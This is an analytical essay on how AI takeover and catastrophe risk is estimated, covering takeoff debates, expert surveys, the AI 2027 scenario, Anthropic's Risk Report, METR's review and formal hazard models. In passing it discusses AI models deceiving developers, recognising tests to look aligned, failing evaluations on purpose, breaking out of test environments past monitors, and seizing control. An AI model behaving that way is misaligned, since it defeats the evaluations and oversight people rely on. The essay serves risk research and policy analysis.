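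Hanson's comparison isn't reassuring about speed either, because an economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about whether one project would capture the gains.

Events since then have given both Yudkowsky and Hanson some support. In the online discussion *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, one participant considered a few of the questions settled but reserved judgment on most, and another pointed out that compute had mattered far more than Yudkowsky's account implied. The leading companies have also stayed close together, which fits Hanson's point about leaks. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the lead among the top American companies at zero to two months. In Yudkowsky's favor, AI now does a growing share of AI research, which the tools of Engelbart's day could not do.

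### Arguing only about direction

Yudkowsky distinguished three kinds of problem. When we understand every part precisely, as with a rocket's path to the moon, we can calculate a result nobody has seen before. When a problem resembles many earlier ones, past results are a better guide than a detailed plan. When the underlying causes change, he thought the best we can do is picture the process and draw rough conclusions when most of the support is on one side. He called this the *weak inside view*, and he did not claim to predict how fast an AI would improve.

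His example was Moore's law, a trend produced by human engineers. If minds that ran a million times as fast replaced them, progress ought to speed up. He was willing to predict a speedup, but not its size or whether the curve would still be exponential.

People can argue that faster progress leaves less time to correct mistakes without choosing a unit of capability or a growth equation. The argument assumes that the warning comes at the same level of capability whatever the pace, and that people need as long as before to respond.

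A smaller margin may still be enough. If people have ten years to finish work that takes one, doubling the pace of AI progress cuts their margin from nine years to four, and they still finish in time. If they have two years, the same doubling leaves no margin.

Directional arguments can also conflict. State hazard, for example, is a reason to prefer a faster takeoff. Finding out which effect is larger means estimating their sizes, which again requires a model. Yudkowsky's condition of lopsided support is therefore important. The support would look lopsided if research ran 50 times as fast while committees still met once a month, but not if research ran 1.5 times as fast and AI also helped with testing.

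### Asking large groups of experts

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents to assume that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and then to give the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30. The table shows the median answers, along with the mean probability that the long-run result would be an existential catastrophe:

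| Group | Replies | Within 2 years | Within 30 years | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% | 6% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% | 18% |

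The overall median of 10 percent therefore partly reflects who answered. People from the conferences on general AI, who were committed to achieving it, made up 42 percent of the replies. The most cited researchers rated fast takeoff half as likely and catastrophe less than half as likely. Only 31 percent of those invited replied, and the rest might have answered differently.

The survey is now mainly of historical interest. The typical respondent gave a 10 percent chance to an outcome close to the AI Futures Project's central case, a takeoff of a year and a half, although the survey and the project start from different milestones.

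The most recent large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, from 2023, gives a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than the survey a year before. The same researchers gave 2116 for the full automation of labour. Automation also requires companies to adopt the machines, but 69 years is a long time for companies to adopt machines that already do the work better. Differences in wording alone moved the dates by 10 to 15 years. The answers also predate most of the evidence that people now argue about.

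### What individuals said in November 2026

Individual forecasts are more recent. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Speaking for himself in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and are in control. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) quotes him as saying that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

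Christiano also thinks that if nobody slows down, the chance of superintelligence within a year is about one in three, and the chance of a takeover in that time is significantly more than 10 percent. If a takeover that soon requires superintelligence, his figures imply that superintelligence would lead to a takeover more than 30 percent of the time. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives his three-year figure as near 50 percent if the laboratories take no proactive steps. A steady risk of 10 percent a year would add up to only 27 percent over three years, so he must expect the danger to grow, precautions to make a large difference, or both.

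Paul Christiano's estimates have changed a lot, though the milestones may not be identical. In an earlier interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano*, his timelines were 15 percent by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month, and to METR's findings about Anthropic.

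In the same month, Patel went from thinking superintelligence was at least most of a decade away to expecting it by 2030. Ege Erdil, a researcher who debated on Patel's podcast on 27 November, was more sceptical. He gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Spread evenly over the two years, his 20 percent is about 10 percent a year, roughly a third of the 33 percent Christiano gave for the first year alone. They disagree less than the words "imminent" and "2040" suggest.

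Mowshowitz describes a wave of new forecasts in response to one METR report, so those forecasts shouldn't be counted as independent evidence. He also complains that much of the report should have surprised nobody, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace. If he is right, some of the old forecasts were careless, which is a reason to be wary of the new ones too.

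Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years at 20 percent, but he cautioned in a session covered by dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* that these numbers are "all just gut feelings".

### How accurate are the forecasters?

Müller and Bostrom worried that predictions of human-level AI tend to put it about 25 years away, no matter when they are made. Forecasts over shorter periods are easier to check. The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which its team later grades. Of 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. Without a stated probability for each, we can't tell whether getting 48 percent fully right is a poor record or a good one for bold predictions.

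Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which forecasters made errors in both directions. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents expected the best score on a software engineering test to reach 88 percent by the end of the year, and it reached 81. They also expected the leading AI companies to earn only about half of what they did, so a single correction for optimism would not have helped.

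Nobody has a track record of forecasting catastrophes. Suppose one person gives an AI takeover next year a 10 percent chance, another gives it 1 percent, and no takeover happens. The first person had given that result a 90 percent chance and the second 99 percent, so the odds in favour of the first person's view fall by only 9 percent. It would take more than seven such years to halve them. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge anyone's calibration, and the forecasts that matter most here are the hardest to resolve.

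### Why experts disagree

People with the same data can reach opposite conclusions. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break down arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast into facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk: 106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. When they paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from other speakers, the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82 percent of the pairs about existential risk, compared with 37 percent of the pairs about jobs.

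The two sides seldom disagreed about current facts. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what today's systems can do. They disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. The formal models also have to make assumptions about both.

Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and a speaker's stated reasons may not be the real ones. Still, Koçak and colleagues note that an earlier project brought opposing experts together for months, found that their views converged little, and reached a similar diagnosis. If the disagreement is about the future and about causes, another measurement of today's models will change few minds unless people have agreed beforehand on what it would show. The November updates are a partial exception because METR had measured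 the pace of improvement, which bears directly on one of the disputed forecasts.

### Writing the future as a story

Writing a scenario, such as *AI 2027*, is another way to judge the risk. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote theirs one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments and companies involved and decide what each would do next. More than 100 people also commented on drafts. The team later wrote a second, more hopeful ending from roughly the same premises.

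Writing a scenario forces writers to notice details that a list of probabilities can leave out. If a company in the scenario discovers that its best model may be deceiving it, the writers must say who has the authority to decide whether to keep using the model, and what a rival is doing at the time. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare the task to predicting how a third world war would go. They call it impossible but still worth attempting, just as armed forces try to predict how a war over Taiwan would go.

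In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. Measurable quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule:

- The scenario had the best score on the software engineering test rising from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.
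- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- The scenario put the leading company's rivals three to nine months behind. The real gap was much smaller.
- AI had sped up software research less than predicted, mainly because the team had overestimated the speed-up at the start of 2025.

The 65 percent figure comes from averaging over categories of predictions. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75 percent, but 7 of the 15 were about compute, which the team considers less central. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, its one-year takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, the team got mid-2028 to mid-2030. Mowshowitz reports that the team's timelines had shrunk dramatically by November.

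This is a respectable record for a forecast with so many checkable details. But the AI Futures Project graded itself, and revenue and test scores are evidence only about the early part of the forecast, not about whether a later model would deceive its developers or whether a committee would vote to keep using it.

Adding detail to a story can make it more convincing even though it makes the story less probable, since the world must match every detail. Writers can't remove this effect by being careful. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in the early 1980s with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second event can't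 be more likely than the first, but the second group gave higher estimates because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

The theft of a model, the race with China and the close vote in *AI 2027* could affect readers in the same way. Readers can counter this by asking how likely the outcome is by any route, and by using the story to find decisions that need preparation. Sarma and colleagues recommend the second approach. Defence planners, for example, prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

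### Judging from today's systems

The most concrete evidence comes from testing existing models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August 2026, argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models is unlikely. It argues that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that known misalignment would do little harm, and that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. It adds that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm from any misalignment that does exist. The evidence against severe unnoticed misalignment includes experience with earlier models and experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned.

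In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

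The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. METR had far more access for its November assessment of the pace of Anthropic's research, but it found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine the evidence.

When a model's risk is judged to be low, the reason matters more than the judgment itself. Good alignment may carry over to a stronger model built in the same way, but a conclusion that rests on the model being too weak to do great harm stops holding as capability rises. METR's October review assessed the risk as of July. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, in which case those three months contained about six months of progress at the old pace. The method works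 less well when capability rises quickly, which is when people most want to use it.

Anthropic lists two limitations that make extrapolation even harder. Capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test would produce the same reassuring results as a well-aligned one.

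### Deciding without a reliable probability

Governments and companies have to act even if none of these methods gives them a number they trust. One rule they can use is precaution. In the version governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Under a stricter version, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

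Christiano's main proposal is precautionary in this sense. He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. He expects that to take at least months, and possibly six to twelve. If the algorithms were stolen and the companies later needed to slow down for safety, the thief could keep going. Constantin reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. The proposal doesn't depend on whether the yearly risk is 3 percent or 10 percent. Christiano admits that few people share his view.

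The main objection to precaution, pressed by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is that the strict version can forbid everything. Continuing AI development might lead to an AI takeover, but pausing it might hand the lead to a less careful rival or delay a medicine that would have stopped a pandemic. People who invoke the principle usually have only one of these worst cases in mind. The Rio version avoids this problem but doesn't specify how much a measure may cost before it stops being worthwhile.

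Another rule is to choose actions that do reasonably well whichever model turns out to be right. One way to do this is to minimise the largest *regret*, the difference between the loss from an option and the loss from the best option in the same circumstances. Suppose the losses, on a scale from 0 to 100, are as follows:

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff with a clear warning | Fast takeoff without warning |
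|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at full speed | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Prepare now, pause at a warning | 5 | 45 | 100 |
| Pause now | 40 | 20 | 20 |

On the first two columns alone, the strict precautionary rule favours pausing now, because the worst loss from pausing is 40, compared with 45 for preparing and 100 for continuing. The regret rule favours preparing, which is at most 25 points worse than the best choice, while pausing now can be 40 points worse and continuing 80.

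Sarma and colleagues recommend a strategy much like the middle row, with triggers for reconsidering plans. One trigger is an AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own. On METR's latest figures, time horizons would reach two 40-hour weeks in about six months, so any government response to that trigger has to be nearly ready now. Mowshowitz applies the same test to plans in general, and considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

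The main objection to robust choice is that the answer depends on which possibilities are listed. If we add the third column, preparing can be 80 points worse than the best option, and the regret rule now favours pausing immediately. The rule doesn't use probabilities, but somebody still had to decide whether a fast takeoff without warning was likely enough to include.

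## What would a formal model need before its numbers could be trusted?

A formal model could improve on intuition about which possibilities to plan for, but only if its inputs were measured rather than drawn from that same intuition. Existing models fall short of this in different places, and their gaps suggest seven requirements.

### What the model has to contain

The measure of capability has to track danger, so that two systems with the same score are about equally dangerous. Public benchmarks rarely do this for long. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects on which GPT-3 scored about 43 percent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86 percent in 2023. After that, the leading models bunched together near the top. GPT-4 also guessed missing answer options 57 percent of the time, which suggests that it had seen some of the test in training. Private tests of the abilities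 that matter for loss of control, such as breaking into computers or evading monitors, would be a better basis for a formal model of harm.

The model's growth law needs estimates of both doubling time and generation time, the interval between successive systems. Capability that doubles every six months might grow in six monthly steps of 12 percent or in one large step. A safety team would get six systems to study in the first case and one in the second.

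The hazard rate should depend on something people can observe before a catastrophe. Suppose AI agents break out of their test environments twice a month, monitors miss one breakout in ten, and one missed breakout in twenty leads to a permanent loss of control. The hazard is then

2 × 1/10 × 1/20 = 0.01,

or 1 percent a month. A laboratory could count the breakouts and estimate how many its monitors miss by staging some itself. The last factor would still be a judgment, but a rise in either of the others would give a warning. Gan's hazard rate contains nothing of this kind. It rises with capability along a curve chosen to produce the 75 percent.

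The model also needs a measurement of how much protection improves with research. Researchers could start by planting faults in models and having a separate team look for them. If the team misses 40 percent of the faults with this year's methods and 20 percent with next year's, a year of research has halved the danger from faults of that sort. Gan's fitted value implies that the danger halves every eight months. Trying the old methods on a stronger model would show how much of the knowledge carries over. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the result would probably be too optimistic.

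The model would need rival developers that respond to one another. Gan's main model represents the rival only as a 12-month deadline. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* lets three laboratories respond to one another, but takes the growth of compute as given. Gan points out that a laboratory allowed to use only a certain share of its compute for research could invest in more compute to regain its speed. A model that omits this response will overestimate the limit's effect.

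A probability also needs a stated period, or an event after which the danger is over. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 11 percent over one year and 70 percent over ten, so a monthly limit that looks strict can permit a large total. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling of 4.9 percent a month, applied for up to 30 months, guarantees only that the probability of catastrophe stays below 77 percent. The best-protected policy in the scenario stays far below that figure because its hazard is under the ceiling most of the time.

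The last requirement is a test on data that the modeller did not use. Reproducing the 75 and 40 percent figures does not test Gan's model, because Gan fitted it to both. A modeller could test it by fitting it to events up to some date, publishing its predictions for the following year, and comparing them with what happened. This method could test predictions about breakouts and detection rates long before it could test predictions about catastrophe.

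### What the main models contain

The table compares five models. "Data" means that at least some of the values come from measurements, "assumed" means that the modeller chose them by judgment, and "absent" means that the model has no term for the requirement.

| Requirement | Forethought's software growth model | AI Futures Project's takeoff model | Gan's pacing model | Bostrom's timing model | Carlsmith's six premises |
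|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability measure linked to harm | absent | assumed | assumed | absent | assumed |
| Growth law with generation times | data on growth only | data on growth only | assumed | absent | absent |
| Hazard linked to observable precursors | absent | absent | hazard assumed, no precursors | hazard assumed, no precursors | assumed |
| Response of protection | absent | absent | assumed | assumed | absent |
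| Reactions of rivals | absent | absent | assumed, as a fixed deadline | absent | absent |
| End of the danger | absent | absent | assumed, at the last milestone | assumed, at launch | assumed, in 2070 |
| Tests against new data | absent | some | absent | absent | absent |

Carlsmith gets "assumed" for precursors because one of his premises is a failure that does a trillion dollars of damage, which people would certainly notice. The AI Futures Project gets "some" for tests because it graded the 2025 predictions in *AI 2027*, though those predictions came from the scenario and not directly from the takeoff model.

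The two models with data on growth do not include a hazard. The three that estimate the chance of catastrophe rely on judgment for nearly all the inputs that determine it. Using a measured growth path in Gan's equations would improve the dates, but the size of the hazard would still be a guess.

### What a record of growth can show

More data would help with only some of these gaps. Ord's work on singular growth implies that no finite stretch of growth can show whether a singularity will follow. If the growth exponent is 1.2 until AI is a hundred times better than today and 0.8 from then on, someone who measured only the first part would wrongly predict a singularity. If the exponents were reversed, they would fail to predict a singularity that does occur.

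Measurement error makes this worse. Ord thinks current measures of intelligence are far too noisy to show whether the exponent is above or below a nearby threshold. He suggests two other kinds of evidence: how the exponent has been changing, and how quickly and how far generation times can fall.

This limit is less serious for estimating harm than it sounds, because a regulator mainly needs to know how fast capability will rise over the next factor of ten or a hundred. The modeller still has to state the range over which the growth law is supposed to hold, and have some evidence from within it.

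### What a record without catastrophes can show

Suppose that the hazard rate is constant and that 36 months pass without a catastrophe. If the rate is λ per month, the chance of such a clean record is e^(−36λ). This falls to 5 percent when

λ = ln 20 ÷ 36 = 0.083.

A hazard above about 8.3 percent a month would therefore have produced a catastrophe in more than 95 percent of cases, so 8.3 percent is the upper limit at 95 percent confidence. That limit is very weak, because it allows a 63 percent chance of catastrophe within the next year.

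The clean record would have to last ln 20 ÷ 0.01, or about 300 months, to support the AI Futures Project's example of a 1 percent monthly cap in this way. Three companies with equal and independent hazards could collect 300 company-months in 100 calendar months, but that is still more than eight years, and the project expects the takeoff to last a year and a half.

Even the weak limit holds only if the hazard stays constant, and it won't in a takeoff. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the hazard rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month over 18 months. The scenario's equations give a cumulative hazard of only 0.16 for the first 12 months, so there is an 85 percent chance that they pass without a catastrophe. After 12 months without a catastrophe, someone who treated the hazard as constant would put its upper limit at 0.25 a month. The hazard at the end is nearly five times that, and the chance of a catastrophe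 in the remaining six months is 71 percent.

Even if the regulator knew the shape of the hazard curve and only its height were in doubt, it would learn almost nothing from a first year without a catastrophe. That year contains about 11 percent of the scenario's total hazard, so getting through it would rule out only cumulative hazards above 26 for the whole takeoff. A cumulative hazard of just 5 already makes catastrophe 99 percent likely. This is the main reason to count precursors, which happen often enough for the regulator to detect a rising rate while there is still time to act.

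### The chance that the model is wrong

A calculated probability is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, work out how to allow for a flaw in the theory, in the way the model represents the problem, or in the arithmetic. The formula is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the model is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

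Suppose a model gives a 1 percent risk, it has a 20 percent chance of being flawed, and the risk in that case is 30 percent. The total is

0.01 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.068,

or 6.8 percent. Nearly nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. Better safety measures that cut the model's own figure from 1 to 0.1 percent would lower the total only to 6.1 percent. Checking the model thoroughly enough to halve the chance of a flaw would lower it to 3.9.

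The test case in *Probing the Improbable* is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. If the safety argument had even a one-in-a-million chance of being flawed, and disaster were a one-in-a-million event in that case, the risk would be 10⁻¹². That is still tiny, but it is more than 10²⁸ times the calculated figure, so we can learn almost nothing about the real risk from the calculation.

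Models of AI takeoff give much larger probabilities, and correcting for a possible flaw in them can raise or lower the estimate. With the same 20 percent chance of a flaw and the same 30 percent fallback estimate, a model's estimate of 75 percent falls to 66 percent. Someone who distrusts a pessimistic model can reasonably move towards the probability they would assign without it, which may not be low.

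Rerunning a model with different inputs can't replace this correction. Gan's reruns with a lower overall risk, for example, keep the same equations and would repeat any mistake in them. A second model based on different assumptions would be more informative. If two models each had an independent 20 percent chance of being flawed and both gave a risk of 1 percent, the chance that both were flawed would be 4 percent, and the total risk would fall from 6.8 to 2.2 percent. Gan's four papers can't serve as independent checks on one another, since they share the hazard equation and the 75 percent figure.

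The formula's weak point is that the modeller has to guess two more numbers. No one can look up a figure such as a one-in-five chance of being wrong. Experience with earlier models gives some idea of the values, and the field has one well-documented case.

### A curve that reaches infinity from any starting point

In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. It examines the simulation used in the AI 2027 scenario to forecast when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. One version of the simulation extends the trend in METR's time horizon, defined here as the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time. The horizon starts at 15 minutes, with a doubling time of 4.5 months. In the faster of this version's two main variants,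 each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

If the first doubling takes T₀ months and each is shorter by a fraction α, the first n doublings take

T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) ÷ α.

As n grows, this approaches T₀ ÷ α, which is 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever the starting horizon is. When titotal put a date in 2030 into the equation, he got a complex number.

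One of the forecasters' own thresholds, a horizon of ten years, shows the effect most clearly. At 2,000 working hours a year, this is 80,000 times the starting horizon, or 16.3 doublings, and the curve reaches it in 37 months. If AI in 2025 could manage only tasks of 15 *nanoseconds*, the curve would need another 36 doublings but would reach the threshold in 45 months, only eight months later. With a constant doubling time, the same change would add more than 13 years.

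A Reddit user tried this in the full simulation. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035, presumably because the simulation also gave about 40 percent weight to ordinary exponential growth.

Much of the result thus came from the shape of the curve, though readers would expect it to come from the data. The fraction α was the most important number in the curve, yet the original version set it at 10 percent with no uncertainty. At 5 percent, the ten-year horizon arrives after 51 months, and at 15 percent after 28.

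The forecasters gave three reasons for a curve that speeds up. The first was that going from week-long to year-long tasks may require fewer new skills than going from hour-long to week-long ones, an argument titotal considered underdeveloped. The second was that horizons had recently doubled every 3.5 months, compared with 7 months over the longer period, but titotal thought a one-off change to a faster exponential fitted this just as well. The third was that companies now release models sooner after training them. If valid at all, this was evidence against a speeding-up curve, and the forecasters agreed to remove it.

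In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project disagreed with most of the criticisms but accepted that the model had important limitations and "a few outright errors". Fixing the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved one forecaster's median from August 2027 to November 2029, nearly doubling the time remaining from the scenario's publication in April 2025. The project argued that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that vibes and a model together are better than vibes alone. *The practical value of flawed models*, a sympathetic response to the critique, also describes the accelerating curve as suspicious. Its author had earlier set the chance of such growth to about zero when trying out the code.

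The defence is right that a published model has an advantage over a hunch, because an outsider could find the flaw and the forecasters could measure its effect. But that advantage doesn't justify the confidence many readers took from the graphs. Sarma and colleagues complain that nobody systematically reproduces influential forecasts or checks their code for errors. Here, a physicist with no special knowledge of AI did the checking in spare time, after almost a million people had visited the project's website.

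Newer data allow a rough test. Starting from spring 2025, the accelerating curve implies a doubling time of about 2.6 months by November 2026, while the constant alternative stays at 4.5. METR's estimate that month was 3.6, roughly halfway, so it doesn't clearly favour either curve. The comparison isn't exact because METR's figure is for tasks that AI completes half the time. Progress did speed up, as the forecasters expected, but that doesn't show the 10 percent rule is correct.

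### Are such probabilities fit for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can count how often similar houses burned down, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from a well-tested theory, but extinction by AI has no similar cases and no such theory. That leaves personal judgment, and nobody can check whether someone is good at judging an event that has never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that a number drawn from a forecaster's intuition isn't such a reason. They recommend that governments choose policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones.

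Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when advanced AI would arrive, in which experts' forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". They rate specific dates as a weak signal and trends in compute and investment as much stronger ones. Forecasts can also affect when advanced AI arrives, because predicting an early date attracts money and talent that may speed up development.

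The usual reply is that a decision implies a probability whether or not anyone states it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned before the fatal 1986 launch that it might be unsafe. They had no large statistical trials to draw on, but managers still had to launch or wait, and the engineers' rough judgment was the best evidence available. On this view, risk management always involves imprecise and contested probabilities, and doing nothing is one of the options.

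Suppose a pause would halve the risk of catastrophe and cost 1 percent as much as the catastrophe. The pause is worthwhile if half the risk is more than 1 percent, so a government that refuses it is acting as though the risk were below 2 percent. The government only needs to judge whether the risk is above or below 2 percent, not estimate it exactly. Gan lists several estimates for comparison: medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers, 25 percent for a takeover by 2100 from the group Samotsvety Forecasting, and 75 percent from the AI Futures Project. These estimates cover different events and periods, but all are above 2 percent.

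If the pause instead caused a loss 20 percent as large as the catastrophe would, the threshold would be 40 percent, and some of the same estimates would be above it and others below. Unreliable probabilities can therefore be good enough to justify precautions that cause small losses but useless for deciding on those that cause large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against measures that cause large losses and that only a high estimate can justify, though the reply is also correct that rejecting those measures requires a view about the risk.

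A related worry is that this reasoning would let anyone justify forbidding anything by claiming a tiny chance of an enormous disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This answers the objection, but it relies on the estimates whose quality is in dispute.

### What aviation and nuclear engineers have

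Aviation regulators do set numerical limits on catastrophe. The AI Futures Project contrasts its figure of 1 percent a month with the US Federal Aviation Administration's rule, which allows a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight-hours. One percent a month is about 14,000 times that hourly rate, for a far worse event.

No manufacturer could show by flying a new aircraft that it meets the limit, since that would take about 3 billion hours without a catastrophe, or more than 300,000 years for a single plane. Engineers work from the parts instead. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, and the plane crashes only if all three fail in the same hour, the rate is

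1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = one in a billion.

Engineers can measure a rate of one failure per 1,000 hours on a test bench. Nuclear engineers estimate failure rates for pumps, valves and generators from decades of operating records. They also estimate how close each near miss came to damaging the reactor core. Models of AI harm lack this kind of link between precursors and catastrophe.

The calculation holds only if the failures are independent. If just 1 percent of one system's failures have a cause that disables all three, the rate rises 10,000-fold, to one in 100,000. AI systems are especially prone to such shared failures. A laboratory that uses three copies of a model to monitor a fourth has four systems with the same training and probably the same blind spots. An AI model also has no parts with stable failure rates, and its behaviour can change with the next release.

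Some researchers are nevertheless adapting these methods. Jackson and colleagues recommend fault trees and Bayesian networks. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) adapts the engineer's test for components that have never failed, applying it to dangerous tasks with several stages, such as an AI agent setting up its own servers. Evaluators often split such a task into milestones, start the agent just before each one, and let it try a few times. If it fails every time, the result is called a "clean sheet".

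What a test record with no successes shows about an agent depends mostly on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Suppose a task has four milestones, each with a 10 percent chance of success per attempt, and the agent gets 100 attempts. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, its chance of finishing is at most 1 percent. If it keeps its progress, the chance is 99 percent. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that, in the first case, ten failures and no successes at each of four milestones establish with 97.5 percent confidence that the agent has at most a 1 percent chance of finishing within 169 attempts. In the second case, the same record supports that bound for only 10 attempts. A developer who reports such a record therefore also needs to report whether the agent can save its progress.

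The method assumes that, whatever has happened before, the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than it was in the test. The test itself can't check this assumption, and an average success rate isn't enough to support it. Suppose an agent succeeds at everything it attempts on one occasion in ten and fails at everything on the others. Separate tests of two milestones would each show a 10 percent success rate, which suggests a 1 percent chance of passing both with one attempt at each on the same occasion. The true chance is 10 percent. Unlike a valve, an agent might also recognise tests and fail them on purpose, however many were run.
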